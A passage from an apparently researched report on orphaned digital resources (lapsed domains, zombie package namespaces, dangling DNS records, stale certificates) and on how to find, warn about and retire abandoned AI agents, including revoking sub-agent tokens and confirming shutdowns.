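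At Maven Central, a publisher who loses the domain can keep publishing. The domain's new holder can also apply for the namespace, though Maven Central reviews such requests by hand. Among 4,053 zombie namespaces with a known start date, 547 had published new versions since becoming zombies, and 214 had done so after somebody re-registered the domain. The study didn't compare signing keys or code, so many of these publishers may be the original maintainers. Maven Central's operator announced in 2024 that it had disabled accounts tied to expired domains, but the researchers found zombie namespaces with new releases as late as 2026.

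The gasless method keeps the link in the domain's DNS records, and ENS reads it there each time somebody uses the name. If the domain lapses, the record disappears too, and the link stops working within minutes. The zero in the table therefore follows from the design and isn't a count. Since late 2025, more than 10,000 gasless links have lost their DNS record and stopped working. The researchers argue that every one would have become a permanent zombie under the on-chain method. That is probably too strong, since some owners may have deleted the record but kept the domain.

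### How far the comparison can be trusted

The three systems differ in users and age. The ENS data cover seven years and the Maven Central data about twenty, but the certificate data cover only six months. The researchers suggest that software publishers care more about continuity than people experimenting with cryptocurrency do, which would explain why Maven Central has a smaller share of zombies than ENS, despite being older.

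The certificate figure is the hardest to compare. The researchers think 2.7% overstates the share among all web certificates, because new domains are unusually short-lived. But no domain in a six-month sample had reached its first annual renewal, which is when the largest group of ENS and Maven Central links broke. So the gap between 2.7% and 24% doesn't measure how much expiry helps.

A percentage can also fall without any improvement. The ENS share dropped to 7% in late 2022 because many people created new links, while all the old zombies remained.

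All three counts are probably somewhat low. Registries don't publish ownership histories, so the researchers inferred them from registration dates, lists of active domains and daily lookups. They treated a gap of 80 days or more as a sign that a domain had lapsed. If one company sells a domain to another without letting it lapse, the registration date stays the same and the method can't detect the change of owner.

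The comparison is still informative because the mechanisms explain the pattern. A certificate expires on a set date no matter who owns the domain, whereas an on-chain link has no expiry date.

### The stock of orphans

In a steady state, the number of orphans equals the number of new ones per day multiplied by the average number of days they last. If ten appear every day and each lasts 45 days, there will be 450 at any given time.

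As a made-up example, suppose a company's staff abandon ten agent permissions every day. Suppose also that a permission with an expiry date lapses unless its owner renews it on that date, and that people leave at random points in the term. On average, an orphaned permission then has half its term left when its owner leaves.

| Rule (invented example) | Average life of an orphan | Orphans after one year | Orphans after five years |
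|---|---|---|---|
| No expiry | Unlimited | 3,650 | 18,250 |
| Expiry after 90 days | 45 days | 450 | 450 |
| Expiry after 7 days | 3.5 days | 35 | 35 |

Expiry makes the total number of orphans level off instead of growing for as long as the company exists, even though people are just as careless as before.

Real certificates lasted longer as zombies than this example implies, with a median of 75 days out of a usual 90-day term. Nearly four in five of their domains disappeared within 18 days of registration, so most certificates still had nearly their whole term left at that point.

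Certificate terms are getting shorter. Let's Encrypt, which issued most of the certificates in the study, plans to cut its default term from 90 days to 45 by 2027 and already offers six-day certificates. An industry rule will cap all web certificates at 47 days by 2029. The researchers expect these changes to halve the number of zombies, but they base this on the same arithmetic, and nobody can check it against data until the changes happen.

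### Why revocation made so little difference

A certificate authority can revoke a certificate before it expires, but this happened to only 4.3% of the 675,000 zombie certificates whose end the researchers observed. Revocation removed a median of 82 days, or 92% of the time a revoked zombie had left. Because it was so rare, it shortened the total life of these zombies by only about 4% (92% of 4.3%), whereas halving the term of every certificate would shorten it by about half.

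The study doesn't establish why revocation was so rare, but weak incentives and missing information may explain it. The former holder no longer has an interest in the domain, and a new holder may not know that an old certificate exists. The certificate authority could revoke the certificate, but it isn't notified when a domain lapses. Some former holders may also have wanted to keep their certificates. About 40% of the zombies came from domains that disappeared within five days, while a buyer can still return a domain cheaply. Someone collecting valid certificates in bulk for later misuse would return domains in this period. But registrars also remove abusive domains quickly, so 40% is an upper limit on the share that came from this practice.

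Certificates were revoked more often if someone new had registered the domain before they expired (11.6%, compared with 3.9% for the rest). But even in that group, about 88% ran until they expired.

### Checking again

A system that can't put an end date on its links can recheck them. In the zombie study, most of the ENS and Maven Central links broke shortly after an anniversary of the domain's registration, when the owner failed to renew it, and the first anniversary was the worst. Only 1% of the Maven Central zombies and 2.4% of the ENS ones came from domains that disappeared within their first year. A yearly check just after the renewal date would therefore find most zombies soon after they form.

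PyPI, the Python registry, now makes such checks on its users' email domains to prevent takeovers like that of ctx, as PyPI's *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025) explains. No public record directly shows whether a domain has expired, so PyPI uses a commercial service that reports each domain's status. When a domain enters the 30-day redemption period, in which only the old holder can recover it, PyPI marks the email address as unverified and stops sending password resets there, but leaves the account and its packages unchanged.

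This works because of the timing. After redemption, a domain spends five more days pending deletion, so a stranger must wait at least 35 days from the start of redemption to buy it. PyPI runs the job daily with a 30-day interval, which presumably means it checks each domain about once a month. At least one check should therefore happen before a stranger can buy the domain.

By August 2025, PyPI had withdrawn verification from over 1,800 email addresses. About 1,500 of these seem to come from the first pass in June, which would leave about 300 from the following ten weeks. If so, the first pass cleared a backlog that had built up over many years, and about 30 new cases appear each week.

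These are counts of addresses, and nobody knows how many takeovers the checks prevented. PyPI doesn't report how many of the accounts had packages that anybody used. Accounts active since the start of 2024 have a second login factor, so an attacker who controlled the email address would still have had to get past that. PyPI mentions only one earlier takeover of this kind on its own site, so a few years without another wouldn't prove much.

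The checks miss domains that change hands without expiring. PyPI assumes that the parties to a transfer are acting together, which is usually right, but the buyer may still be untrustworthy. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* cites an attacker who bought a company whose WordPress plugin was installed on more than 20,000 sites, then published versions with a backdoor.

### Registrars that created orphans by cleaning up

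Deleting a domain cleanly can create new orphans elsewhere. Suppose bar.com relies on the name server ns2.foo.com, and foo.com expires. The registrar of foo.com wants to delete it, since otherwise it has to keep a domain that no customer is paying for. But the registry's rules discourage deleting a domain while somebody else's domain depends on one of its name servers, and many registries forbid it. The registrar can't edit bar.com either, because it belongs to another registrar's customer.

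The registrar can, however, rename the server. Some registrars changed names like ns2.foo.com to something like ns2.fooxxxx.biz. A different registry runs .biz, so the .com registry's database accepted the new name without checking that it existed. The registrar could then delete foo.com. The record for bar.com now pointed to fooxxxx.biz, which nobody had registered, and anyone who registered it could answer lookups for bar.com. The owner of bar.com had changed nothing and received no notice. Even buying foo.com back wouldn't have repaired the record.

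Akiwate, Savage and colleagues (2021), in *Risky BIZness*, call these renamed servers sacrificial nameservers. Using nine years of archived records, they found that the practice had exposed 512,000 domains, including some under .gov and .edu, which share a database with .com. Hijackers had gained control of 163,000 of them by registering only 9,173 names. They took over half of these 163,000 domains within five days of the renaming. Most of the hijacked domains showed advertising.

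The researchers began notifying registrars in September 2020 and counted the exposed names again five months later. They also counted how many had disappeared in the same months a year earlier, because exposed domains expire on their own.

| | September 2020 | February 2021 | Fall | Fall a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrificial nameservers | 36,553 | 26,796 | 9,757 | About 4,000 |
| Exposed domains | 53,970 | 40,578 | 13,392 | About 11,000 |

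The notices probably rescued between 2,400 and 8,000 existing domains. Adjusting for the earlier year reduces the apparent effect from 13,000 domains to about 2,400. But the registrar GoDaddy alone corrected 7,877, so either fewer domains expired on their own than in the year before, or many of those GoDaddy corrected would have expired anyway.

Changing the rule for future deletions achieved more. GoDaddy, Enom and Internet.bs agreed to rename servers only to names that strangers couldn't register. By September 2021 they had given such names to about 15,000 servers. The 31,201 domains that depended on those servers would all have become open to hijacking under the old practice. If hijackers had taken about a third of them, as before, they would have gained some 10,000 domains. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of ENS with Maven Central, because the same companies were deleting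 the same kind of domain throughout.

The old cases were much harder to repair, because each affected domain's own registrar or owner had to act. About 3,520 exposed domains also had a working name server, so no outage alerted their owners. Of these, 1,105 already relied partly on a server that a hijacker controlled. Five months after the notices, owners or registrars had fixed fewer than 500.

ICANN (2023) wrote to registrars about the risk. Its security advisory committee had advised domain owners in 2006 to watch for expired name servers themselves. In the *SSAC Report on Registrar Nameserver Management* (ICANN SSAC, 2024), the committee abandoned that advice as unrealistic, since the vast majority of owners lack the skill, and asked registries and registrars to do this instead. It also asked ICANN to publish regular figures on unsafe name servers, which would show whether the remedies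 are working.

The three registrars' remedies had weaknesses. Enom and Internet.bs each chose a domain that they own and must now renew indefinitely. Registrars have abandoned such domains before, and a single lapse could let someone else take over tens of thousands of dependent domains at once. GoDaddy used a shared technical domain whose local operators could intercept requests. A current internet standard, *Best Practices for Deletion of Domain and Host Objects* (Hollenbeck, Carroll and Akiwate, 2025), forbids renaming servers to names that are merely presumed not to exist. It recommends names under sacrificial.invalid, because .invalid is reserved and nobody can register names there. The standard reports that no registrar had yet been seen using this option. Akiwate contributed to both the committee's report and the standard, so they apply his study's findings but don't independently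 confirm them.

### Names that nobody else can have

Expiry and rechecking shorten an orphan's life. Name retirement leaves the orphan where it is but stops a stranger from claiming it.

GitHub blocks reuse of a popular project's old name only for the combination of account and project, such as alice/tool, so a stranger can still register the account name alice. The threshold for a popular project is 100 copies, counting only those made in the week before the owner renamed or deleted the account, according to GitHub's 2018 announcement, quoted in Space Cat, Prince Among Thieves' *GitHub Shouldn't Allow Username Reuse*.

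GitHub's *Repo-jacking explained* (2024) defends the limit on the grounds that retiring a name can inconvenience users, so GitHub does it only where there is a real security reason, and that a hijack of a project below the limit is unlikely to do much damage. This is reasonable for an average project, but one week of copying is a poor measure of how many old programs still depend on a project, and the test of agent skills found seven claimable repositories despite the rule.

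Attackers could also get round the rule for some projects above the limit. PortSwigger's *Renaming accounts opened the door to hijacking* (2022) gives the early history. The security company Checkmarx reported one gap in November 2021. GitHub fixed it in March 2022, but it was open again in May and needed another patch. Checkmarx found a second gap that June, which GitHub closed in September. In March 2023, Checkmarx reported another. According to SecurityWeek, the block failed when an attacker created the project and renamed the account at almost the same moment. GitHub has fixed that gap too.

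GitHub gives no figures for how many names it has retired or claims it has blocked, so there is no before-and-after evidence for the rule. The repeated repairs show that a block on names needs maintenance.

Retirement also uses up names. Nobody can use alice/tool again, which may inconvenience a later Alice with a legitimate tool. GitHub limits this by retiring only the pair of names instead of the whole account. The Space Cat post favors retiring every project name under a deleted account, which would be safer but would use up many more names.

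Cloud providers can also choose part of the name themselves. A stranger who sees foo-shop-x7k2 in an old DNS record can't claim it if the provider assigns the last four characters at random. Frieß and colleagues found no hijacks on Google Cloud, which is consistent with this but is weak evidence. Another option is for the provider to reserve a released name for the customer who had it, or block it, as Amazon did with the storage folders that watchTowr had claimed. Nobody seems to have published counts from before and after a provider adopted either rule.

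Random names protect their former holders only if customers can't request a particular one. Many of the .biz names that registrars invented for sacrificial nameservers contained random strings, but the names appeared in public DNS records, so anybody could copy one and register it.

Software can also stop relying on names. GitHub gives every project a number that stays the same even if the owner renames the project, and a stranger's replacement gets a different number. A program that has saved the number can detect a replacement with one request. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* recommends a related safeguard, protecting whatever lies behind a name with a separate key. For example, a new holder of an ENS name can redirect future payments but can't spend what is already in the old wallet. Maven Central has no such separate key. This approach doesn't use up names, but it works only if the developers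 of the calling software planned for it.

### What expiry breaks

Expiry dates can shut down neglected services that people still need along with abandoned ones. If the Friday compliance scan has no owner but an auditor reads its report, a 90-day limit will stop the scan even though nobody decided to stop it. None of these studies counted such failures, so the evidence covers the benefits of expiry dates much better than the harms.

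Fear of outages shaped several of the weaker rules. Registries restricted the deletion of name servers to keep dependent domains working, which led registrars to rename the servers instead. GitHub redirects old project addresses for the same reason, and acknowledges that this leaves more people exposed if a stranger later takes the old name.

One compromise is to switch something off for a while before deleting it. Hollenbeck and colleagues include an option for a deletion that the registrar can undo. The name servers disappear from the DNS at once, but the registry keeps a record of which domains depended on them and can restore everything during the redemption period. Anyone who still needs the service discovers the problem while the deletion is easy to reverse. This option, too, was untried when they wrote.

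Repeated checks also need to tolerate brief failures, because a domain can fail to respond for one night. In the invented example, waiting for three failed daily checks before acting would leave each orphan in place for about three more days, adding about 30 orphans to the total. That small increase is worth accepting to avoid cutting off a working service by mistake.

Short terms also require more renewals, about four a year for a 90-day permission and 52 for a 7-day one, which is practical only if software handles them. That software has to depend on something that stops when the owner leaves. Certificate renewal meets this requirement because the certificate authority checks each time that the requester controls the domain.

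### What agent platforms have adopted

The official MCP registry checks control of a domain at login, and Model Context Protocol's guide for publishers mentions no later check. A draft change to the registry's software, *feat* (aphansal123, 2025), would add one. Every night, the registry would look again for each publisher's proof of control in the domain's DNS records or on its website, and three failures in a row would trigger an alert. The draft was still unfinished in August 2025. The registry has probably not adopted it, though a guide for publishers wouldn't necessarily mention a background check.

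The registry's rule is still better than Maven Central's in one respect. Publishers have to prove they control a domain each time they log in with it, so someone who has lost the domain can't log in with it again. But the existing entries stay in the registry, and the domain's next holder could still take them over.

A nightly check alone wouldn't close that opening. The check would fail while the domain was lapsed, but whoever registered the domain next could log in as the legitimate owner. The registry would also have to freeze the namespace once the domain lapsed, until someone showed they were the original publisher or users had been warned. PyPI's check avoids much of this problem by acting before anyone else can register the domain.

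Publishers can't delete a server from the registry, according to the Model Context Protocol's FAQ. This prevents the mistake through which the developer of pingdomv3 lost his package name, because deletion never frees a name. But a publisher who shuts down a server also can't remove its entry, which may keep listing a web address that later goes up for sale.

Other platforms have adopted individual rules. Google scans daily for orphaned models, which is a form of rechecking, but Hugging Face had not adopted name retirement when researchers last reported on it.

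Expiry is common on agent platforms but often prevents fewer orphans than it seems to. By the arithmetic above, tokens that last an hour should leave almost no orphans. Automatic renewal, as in Anthropic's vaults, cancels that benefit because nothing in the process checks whether anybody still wants the agent. To get the same benefit from expiry as web certificates do, a platform would have to make some renewals depend on an answer from a person responsible for the agent.

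## Did inventories, scans and warnings reduce the number of orphans?

Warnings led some owners to remove their orphans, but most did nothing. In the best-documented campaign on dangling records, 85% of the subdomains were still open to takeover six months later. Central scanning, with staff following up each fault, looks more promising, though the main evidence for it is a government press release. The clearest drop came when an internet registry itself withdrew broken records after their holders didn't respond. No published study appears to show that an inventory alone reduced the number of orphans.

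Inventories, scans and warnings only work if somebody acts on them, and their results are easy to overstate. Some faults disappear without any warning because a site closes or its software updates itself, and some return later. Measuring a campaign's effect therefore requires an unwarned group for comparison and a later recount, but few campaigns had both.

### Warnings about dangling records

In July 2020, researchers found 1,520 exploitable subdomains at 887 popular sites and tried to warn the owners. They looked for contacts in lists of companies that reward bug reports, in a standard contact file on each site, in a database of abuse contacts and in domain registration records. They found no contact for 62% of the domains, so they asked their national computer emergency team to pass the warning on.

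In January 2021 the team retested 1,362 of the subdomains and found that owners had fixed 200 (15%). Many sites had fixed only some of their vulnerable subdomains. There was no unwarned group for comparison, so the 15% includes any subdomains that owners would have fixed anyway and is best read as an upper limit on the warnings' effect.

Owners the team contacted directly fixed 31% of their subdomains, compared with 10% where the warning went through the national team. Direct contact may not account for the whole difference, because a company that publishes a working security contact is probably also better at fixing its faults.

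In a larger campaign, from February to May 2022, volunteers at the Dutch security group DIVD scanned CNAME records under about 30 domain endings and wrote to the owners of vulnerable names. DIVD's case record, *Subdomain Takeovers* (2022), lists the dates of the scans and warnings but not how many owners acted, so it does not show whether the campaign reduced the number of orphans.

### Faulty mail-sender records

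The largest relevant campaign concerned a similar kind of DNS record. A domain's owner can use the Sender Policy Framework (SPF) to publish a list of the servers that may send email from that domain. The list can include another domain's list, which is convenient when an outside company sends the email. If foo.com includes bar.com's list and bar.com's registration lapses, whoever registers bar.com next can add their own server to the list and send forged email from foo.com that passes the SPF check.

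Czybik, Horlboge and Rieck (2023), in *Lazy Gatekeepers*, scanned 12.8 million domains and found errors in the SPF records of 211,018. In May 2023 they sent 111,951 emails to the operators, explaining each error and how to fix it. Two weeks later, 6,931 of the errors (3.3%) were gone. They consider this similar to the 4.1% success rate of an earlier campaign about website flaws.

These records are a fair stand-in for dangling ones in some respects, because the same people edit both in the same DNS settings and most repairs are small. But most of the errors reported in the emails were typing mistakes, circular references or overly long chains of lookups, which a stranger can't exploit by registering a name. The closest equivalent is a record that refers to a missing list, and the researchers sent no warnings about those. There were about 90,700 of these errors, and in 36,743 cases the name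 itself didn't exist.

That omission allows a rough comparison. Subtraction from the published totals gives a fall of 2.9% in the missing-list errors over the same two weeks without any warning, and 3.6% in the errors that operators had been told about. The emails may therefore have made a difference of less than one percentage point. However, some kinds of error are easier to fix than others, and two weeks is a short time for a large organisation to change its DNS settings.

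### Campaigns with an unwarned group

In *Didn't You Hear Me?*, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned more than 24,000 vulnerable websites to receive one of six kinds of email or no email. Some sites ran an outdated version of WordPress, the publishing software. Others had left a Git folder public, which can expose a site's source code and passwords. The team checked every site daily for six weeks and counted it as fixed only if the fault did not return for seven days.

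*Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (2020) tested letters and emails about a privacy fault, some of which mentioned data protection law and fines. *Don't Get Hijacked* (2024) studied name servers that let strangers change DNS records, which is a different fault from a dangling record. Its researchers warned 44 security response teams in 2017 and compared them with 36 teams they had not yet warned.

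| Fault | Fixed after a warning | Fixed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy fault on websites | 56.6% | 9.2% |
| Public Git folders | 24.1% | 13.0% |
| Outdated WordPress | 16.5% | 14.2% |
| Open name servers | 20.4% | 19.2% |
| Domains on open name servers | 14.2% | 22.3% |

The last two rows don't show that warnings were useless or harmful. The 44 teams all belonged to one professional community and the other 36 did not, so the groups may have differed from the start, and the warned teams fixed faults faster at first. But someone who saw only the 20.4% figure would have credited the campaign with repairs that were happening anyway.

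The same problem affects the earlier campaign with the 4.1% success rate, which was run in 2016 and shared several researchers with *Didn't You Hear Me?*. After a month, 25.8% of the warned WordPress sites were no longer vulnerable, compared with 23.3% of the unwarned ones. A report could truthfully describe this as a quarter of warned sites fixed or as a gain of 2.5 percentage points over the unwarned ones.

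### Why neglected sites respond least

WordPress has been able to install security updates automatically since 2013, so a site that still had an old flaw in 2017 was often unmaintained. Stock and colleagues suspect that this is why the WordPress owners responded so weakly. Among the sites they checked whose operators had opened the full report, those that fixed the flaw had last published something 60 days earlier on average, compared with 115 days for those that didn't.

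Nobody maintains an orphan, so the average results of these campaigns probably overstate what a warning can do about one, unless the warning reaches somebody else willing to take responsibility.

Site operators were hard to reach. In the 2017 campaign, they opened the detailed report for only 11% of the sites with public Git folders and 7% of the WordPress sites. Google's spam filters seem to have blocked many of the emails. About 85% of the first messages to addresses beginning "security@" bounced, although an internet standard recommends that organisations have such an address. About three quarters of the operators who opened a report about a public Git folder fixed the fault.

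The privacy campaign did far better, perhaps because its recipients risked a fine. Messages from a university's law researchers worked slightly better than those from its computer scientists (59.7% against 54%), and results for individual groups ranged from 33.9% to 76.3%. A similar letter about a dangling record might also work better than a technical email. But the owner of a forgotten subdomain usually faces no obvious fine, so the 56.6% is a poor predictor of how well warnings about orphans would work.

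A single warning can lead to many fixes if one recipient controls many of the faults. In the campaign about open name servers, three servers accounted for 87% of the roughly 382,000 vulnerable domains. After the researchers wrote to Japan's response team, 92% of the Japanese domains stopped being vulnerable, and about 43,000 vulnerable domains remained worldwide. The Japanese team couldn't find out from the operators what had happened, so the warning may not have been the cause.

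*Don't Get Hijacked* is also unusual in including a follow-up scan. In June 2022, that scan found only 5,495 vulnerable domains, so the problem was nowhere near its old scale. But more than a fifth of those domains had been vulnerable since 2017, despite several rounds of warnings.

### What hosting providers do with a warning

Researchers often send warnings about a website to its hosting company because the company's contact address is easier to find than the owner's. Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues interviewed staff at 24 hosting providers and web agencies in 11 countries about how they handle these warnings (*Behind the Curtain*, 2025). Most of the companies handled them routinely. They removed phishing pages and malware, but regarded the flaw that had let the attacker in as the customer's responsibility.

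Providers have little financial reason to do more. Customers pay low fees, and so many sites are compromised every day that investigating each one would cost more than it earns. Providers also complained that website owners were negligent. The interviews can't show how common each view is, and companies that agree to talk about security may be more diligent than those that refuse.

Responsibility for dangling records is split in a similar way, because the DNS record belongs to the customer, not the cloud provider. The operator of an agent platform is in much the same position when it sees an agent that hasn't run for months. It could tell the customer, but these interviews suggest it would probably leave the decision to them.

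### The UK monitoring service

The UK government has gone further by making its Vulnerability Monitoring Service responsible for following up. The service continuously scans 6,000 public bodies for about 1,000 kinds of weakness, tells each body how to fix what it finds, and tracks each problem until it is fixed. The results come from a February 2026 government press release, *Government cuts cyber-attack fix times by 84% and launches new profession*.

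| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to fix a domain-related weakness | 50 days | 8 days |
| Median time to fix other weaknesses | 53 days | 32 days |
| Critical domain-related weaknesses still open | Not given | 75% fewer |

The service also resolves about 400 confirmed weaknesses a month. These are the best official figures on central follow-up, but they prove less than the headline suggests because the times concern weaknesses, not attacks, and the release doesn't give separate figures for dangling records.

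The release also describes the 50 days in two ways. Its main text says that a weakness could previously "go unnoticed" for nearly two months. The notes at the end say that the times run from the alert to the repair, which excludes any time before the weakness was noticed. The release doesn't say who sent the alerts during the earlier period.

If the median covers only completed repairs, its improvement may also be misleading, because it leaves out the weaknesses that nobody has fixed, which are the most likely to be orphans. The fall in the backlog is more convincing because the backlog includes those weaknesses. By the steady-state arithmetic used earlier, if weaknesses last 84% less time and new ones keep appearing at the same rate, the backlog should shrink by about 84%. The reported fall of 75% is reasonably close, though it covers only critical weaknesses and the arithmetic requires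 an average rather than a median.

There was no comparison group of public bodies outside the service. Repair time for other weaknesses fell by 40%, but the service handles those too, so they can't serve as a comparison. The government also doesn't report how many weaknesses reappeared after a repair. The service probably sped up repairs, since the change is large and two different measures show it. It is unknown how much of the gain came from scanning, clearer advice or follow-up.

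Nick Woodcraft, who runs the service, thinks the wording of the alerts matters. "Rather than talking about the technology, talk about the outcomes," he advised at a conference, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How DSIT Protects Thousands of UK Orgs from Cyber Vulnerabilities* (2026). The privacy campaign provides some evidence that wording matters, but the UK service hasn't published its own test of this.

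Even eight days may be too slow for some faults. When registrars accidentally exposed domains by renaming name servers, hijackers took half of their eventual total within five days. Faster repair mainly helps with weaknesses that attackers haven't found yet, but it also shortens the abuse of those they have.

### Registries that withdrew broken records

The longest series of measurements concerns reverse lookups, which start from a numerical address and return a name. A regional registry allocates the addresses and records which name servers should answer reverse lookups for each block. If those servers stop answering, engineers call the delegation "lame". Like a dangling record, a lame delegation still sends lookups to a server that no longer answers them.

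APNIC, the registry for the Asia-Pacific region, began a clean-up in November 2004. It tested each suspect delegation for 15 days from Australia and Japan, then gave the holder 45 days' notice and withdrew the delegation if the holder didn't repair it. APNIC's *Lame delegation status report* (2006) gives the results.

| Date | Share of delegations that were lame | Stage of the clean-up |
|---|---|---|
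| August 2004 | 18.66% | Not yet started |
| February 2005 | 16.34% | APNIC had contacted only holders with fewer than five lame domains |
| August 2005 | 8% | APNIC had also begun to deal with larger holders |
| February 2006 | About the same | Monitoring continued |

The share of lame domains more than halved and then stayed level for six months. There was no comparison group, but the timing is consistent with APNIC's work causing the drop, since the large fall came only after APNIC turned to the holders with the most lame domains.

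Warnings seem to have caused only a small part of this decline. The report gives an underlying "uncorrected" rate of 16%, apparently the share that would have been lame if APNIC had withdrawn nothing. If so, repairs by holders account for at most 2.7 of the 10.7 percentage points, and withdrawals for the other 8. APNIC concluded that the policy had reached its maximum effect and that the remaining 16% was a matter of communication, training and support.

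Withdrawing lame delegations worked because it didn't require a response from the holder. It was also fairly safe, since these delegations were already failing and the holder could have them restored. According to APNIC's *Lame DNS Reverse Delegation*, holders can remove the block at any time.

AFRINIC, the African registry, later adopted a similar policy. It started from a worse position. Its paper *How lame are our reverse delegations* found that 45.5% of the name-server records for IPv4 addresses were lame, meaning they didn't work properly, in 2016. The registry now scans at the start of every month, sends up to four warnings and removes whatever is still broken after 30 days. AFRINIC also reports finding 40,000 domain entries with lame delegations. Comparing the two figures can't show whether the policy worked, because the first counts name-server records and the second counts domain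 entries, each of which can list several servers.

### Does a list by itself help?

Security advice often starts with an inventory of an organisation's systems, because nobody can retire a system they don't know about. But an organisation can list all its orphans and still leave them all running.

The best-known order of this kind is BOD 23-01, which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued in October 2022. It required federal civilian agencies to search their networks automatically for devices every seven days and to check them for flaws every 14 days. An agency could comply without switching anything off, and there seem to be no published figures on whether agencies ended up with fewer abandoned systems.

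The closest thing to a test is a study of abandoned npm packages. It found that dependency management tools, which work from a list of every package a project uses, made no clear difference to the removal of abandoned packages. Those tools weren't designed to report abandonment, so this is weak evidence about inventories that are. It does suggest that a list isn't enough if nothing flags the abandoned entries.

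The way an organisation compiles its list also matters. Many inventories rely on declarations, which are forms that staff fill in when they set something up. These lists cover carefully run projects better than quick experiments that were later forgotten, so the missing entries are likely to include a high share of the orphans. Declarations also go out of date, because people rarely update them when they leave.

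Discovery starts from evidence that a system leaves behind, whether or not anybody declared it. Each source finds different agents.

| Source | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Agents whose creators filled in the form | Undeclared agents, and changes since the form |
| Access logs | Agents that recently used company systems | Dormant agents, and agents that look like the employee whose login they use |
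| Bills | Agents that cost money to run | Idle agents, free accounts and personal subscriptions |
| Network traffic | Agents that communicate over the company's network | Idle agents, and those running entirely on an outside platform |
| A platform's own list of agents and permissions | Idle agents as well as active ones | Agents on platforms the company doesn't know about |

Logs, bills and traffic can reveal an orphaned agent that still runs every Friday, but an agent that has done nothing for six months leaves no recent trace in them. To find dormant agents, a company has to get from each platform a full list of agents and of the permissions that employees have granted to outside services. Bills and logs still help identify which platforms to check.

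Comparing two lists can also give a rough estimate of how many agents are missing from both. Suppose staff have declared 80 agents, a search finds 100, and 40 appear on both lists. The search found half of the declared agents, so if it also found half of the undeclared ones, the company has about 200 agents. The two lists together contain 140, which leaves about 60 on neither. The real number is probably higher, because undeclared agents are often harder to find.

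### Registers and owners for AI agents

Several security companies now sell registers that discover a customer's agents and record an owner for each. Discovery finds agents that declarations miss, since most security teams in the January survey had come across agents they didn't know about. It is unclear whether this reduces the number of orphans. As of early December 2026, no seller or independent researcher appears to have published counts of orphaned agents before and after customers adopted a register.

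The argument for requiring a named owner is stronger, but such rules haven't been tested directly either. In the campaign on dangling subdomains, the researchers couldn't find a contact for most of the affected domains, and direct warnings were associated with a higher repair rate. An agent with a reachable owner should be easier to retire for the same reason. But the bounced messages to security addresses show that a listed contact is of little use if nobody reads the mail. An agent's owner field will have the same problem once the named employee leaves, unless the company's staff records trigger a transfer to a new owner.

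A company could test a register or an ownership rule cheaply by introducing it in a random half of its departments. On the first day, it would get a full list of agents from each platform and count those that still had working access but no responsible person. It would repeat the count in both halves after six months, and again a year later to see whether the orphans had returned. The counts would have to come from the platforms, because a count based on the register would leave out any agents that were never registered.

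The test should also record what happens when an owner doesn't reply. APNIC withdrew the delegation in that case, and this default accounted for most of the reduction. A register that only sends reminders is more like the email campaigns, which left most faults unfixed. Withdrawing an agent's access is riskier than withdrawing a delegation that has already failed, because an inactive agent may still be due for its next quarterly run.

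## What has to be stopped, withdrawn and kept when an agent is retired?

Whoever retires an agent has to stop new work from starting, withdraw the agent's authority everywhere it has spread, and keep both the names that others still call and the records of what the agent did. Stopping the process is only a small part of this, because keys, sub-agents, queued jobs and public names can all outlast it. The order of these steps also matters, but nobody appears to have tested a complete retirement procedure on working agents. The case for any order therefore rests on failures that researchers measured in other settings and on how the parts work.

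Suppose a company has an agent that handles invoices. Bills arrive at invoices@foo.com, and each new message starts the agent through a webhook. The agent has a key to the company's payment service. It also has two sub-agents. The matching agent compares each bill with the original order, and the purchasing department uses it too. The payment agent schedules the payment. Suppliers' own agents can ask about a bill at invoices.foo.com, which points to foo-invoices, a name the company chose on Microsoft's cloud. The company has now bought accounting software that does the same job.

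### Halting, revoking, removing and deleting

An administrator might describe any of four actions as shutting the agent down.

| Action | Effect on the invoice agent | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Halting the run | The agent stops work on the current bill | The webhook can start it again, and its sub-agents may still be running |
| Revoking a credential | The payment service rejects the agent's key | Payments the service has already accepted, and access through other keys |
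| Removing the identity | The company's login system no longer recognises the agent | Keys that outside services issued directly |
| Deleting data | The agent's memory and files disappear | All of its access |

South advises deleting a retired agent's identity. Revoking its credentials alone can leave the agent registered and trusted by other systems, so somebody who later issues it a new key could restore much of its old access. Staff also have to transfer or close whatever the agent owned.

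Surapani and colleagues propose four states for an agent's identity: registered, active, suspended and retired. Suspension is useful because many of the reasons they list for revoking access are temporary, such as a leaked credential, a changed prompt or poisoned memory. The company may want the agent back after any of these. The retired state keeps a record of the agent after its access ends, so investigators can still trace its past actions.

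South's permanent removal seems to conflict with this, but a company can do both by deleting the agent's account and permissions while keeping a separate record that grants no access. It should also never reuse the old identifier, or the logs of the two agents will be hard to tell apart.

### Sub-agents and passed-on tokens

The invoice agent has given its payment agent a token of its own. If an administrator stops only the invoice agent, the payment agent can continue "invisibly and ungoverned", according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). The paper sensibly recommends passing the stop signal down to sub-agents, but the signal reaches only those that the company's software has a record of.

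The problem is worse with tokens that let the holder make a copy with narrower permissions and pass it on without contacting the issuing service. South describes revocation in such chains as largely unsolved, because there is no clear way to pass it on to every copy. One precaution is to limit how many times a token can be used. If the payment agent's token is good for 20 payments, the agent can't make a 21st even if the revocation never arrives.

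*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a system in which withdrawing an agent's legal authority also invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of its sub-agents. The company would not need the agents to cooperate, but they would lose access only at services that take part in the system.

Cutting off everything below the invoice agent would also stop the matching agent, which purchasing still needs. *VERA* (2026) therefore revokes a single link in the chain of delegation and leaves a shared agent active if another valid chain supports it. Simultaneous withdrawals have to be evaluated together. The matching agent can keep running if only finance or only purchasing ends its link, but it must stop if both do. A program that worked out each withdrawal separately and combined the results would leave it running.

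### When is a shutdown finished?

Revoking exactly the right access may still come too late to stop work already under way. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, found that in all six agent frameworks tested, an action could still take effect after the software had reported a cancellation.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how accurate signs of a shutdown could mislead a careful administrator. The administrator receives confirmation of the cancellation, revokes the agent's token and sees the process exit. But a queue has already accepted a message from the agent, and a remote worker later acts on it under the agent's authority.

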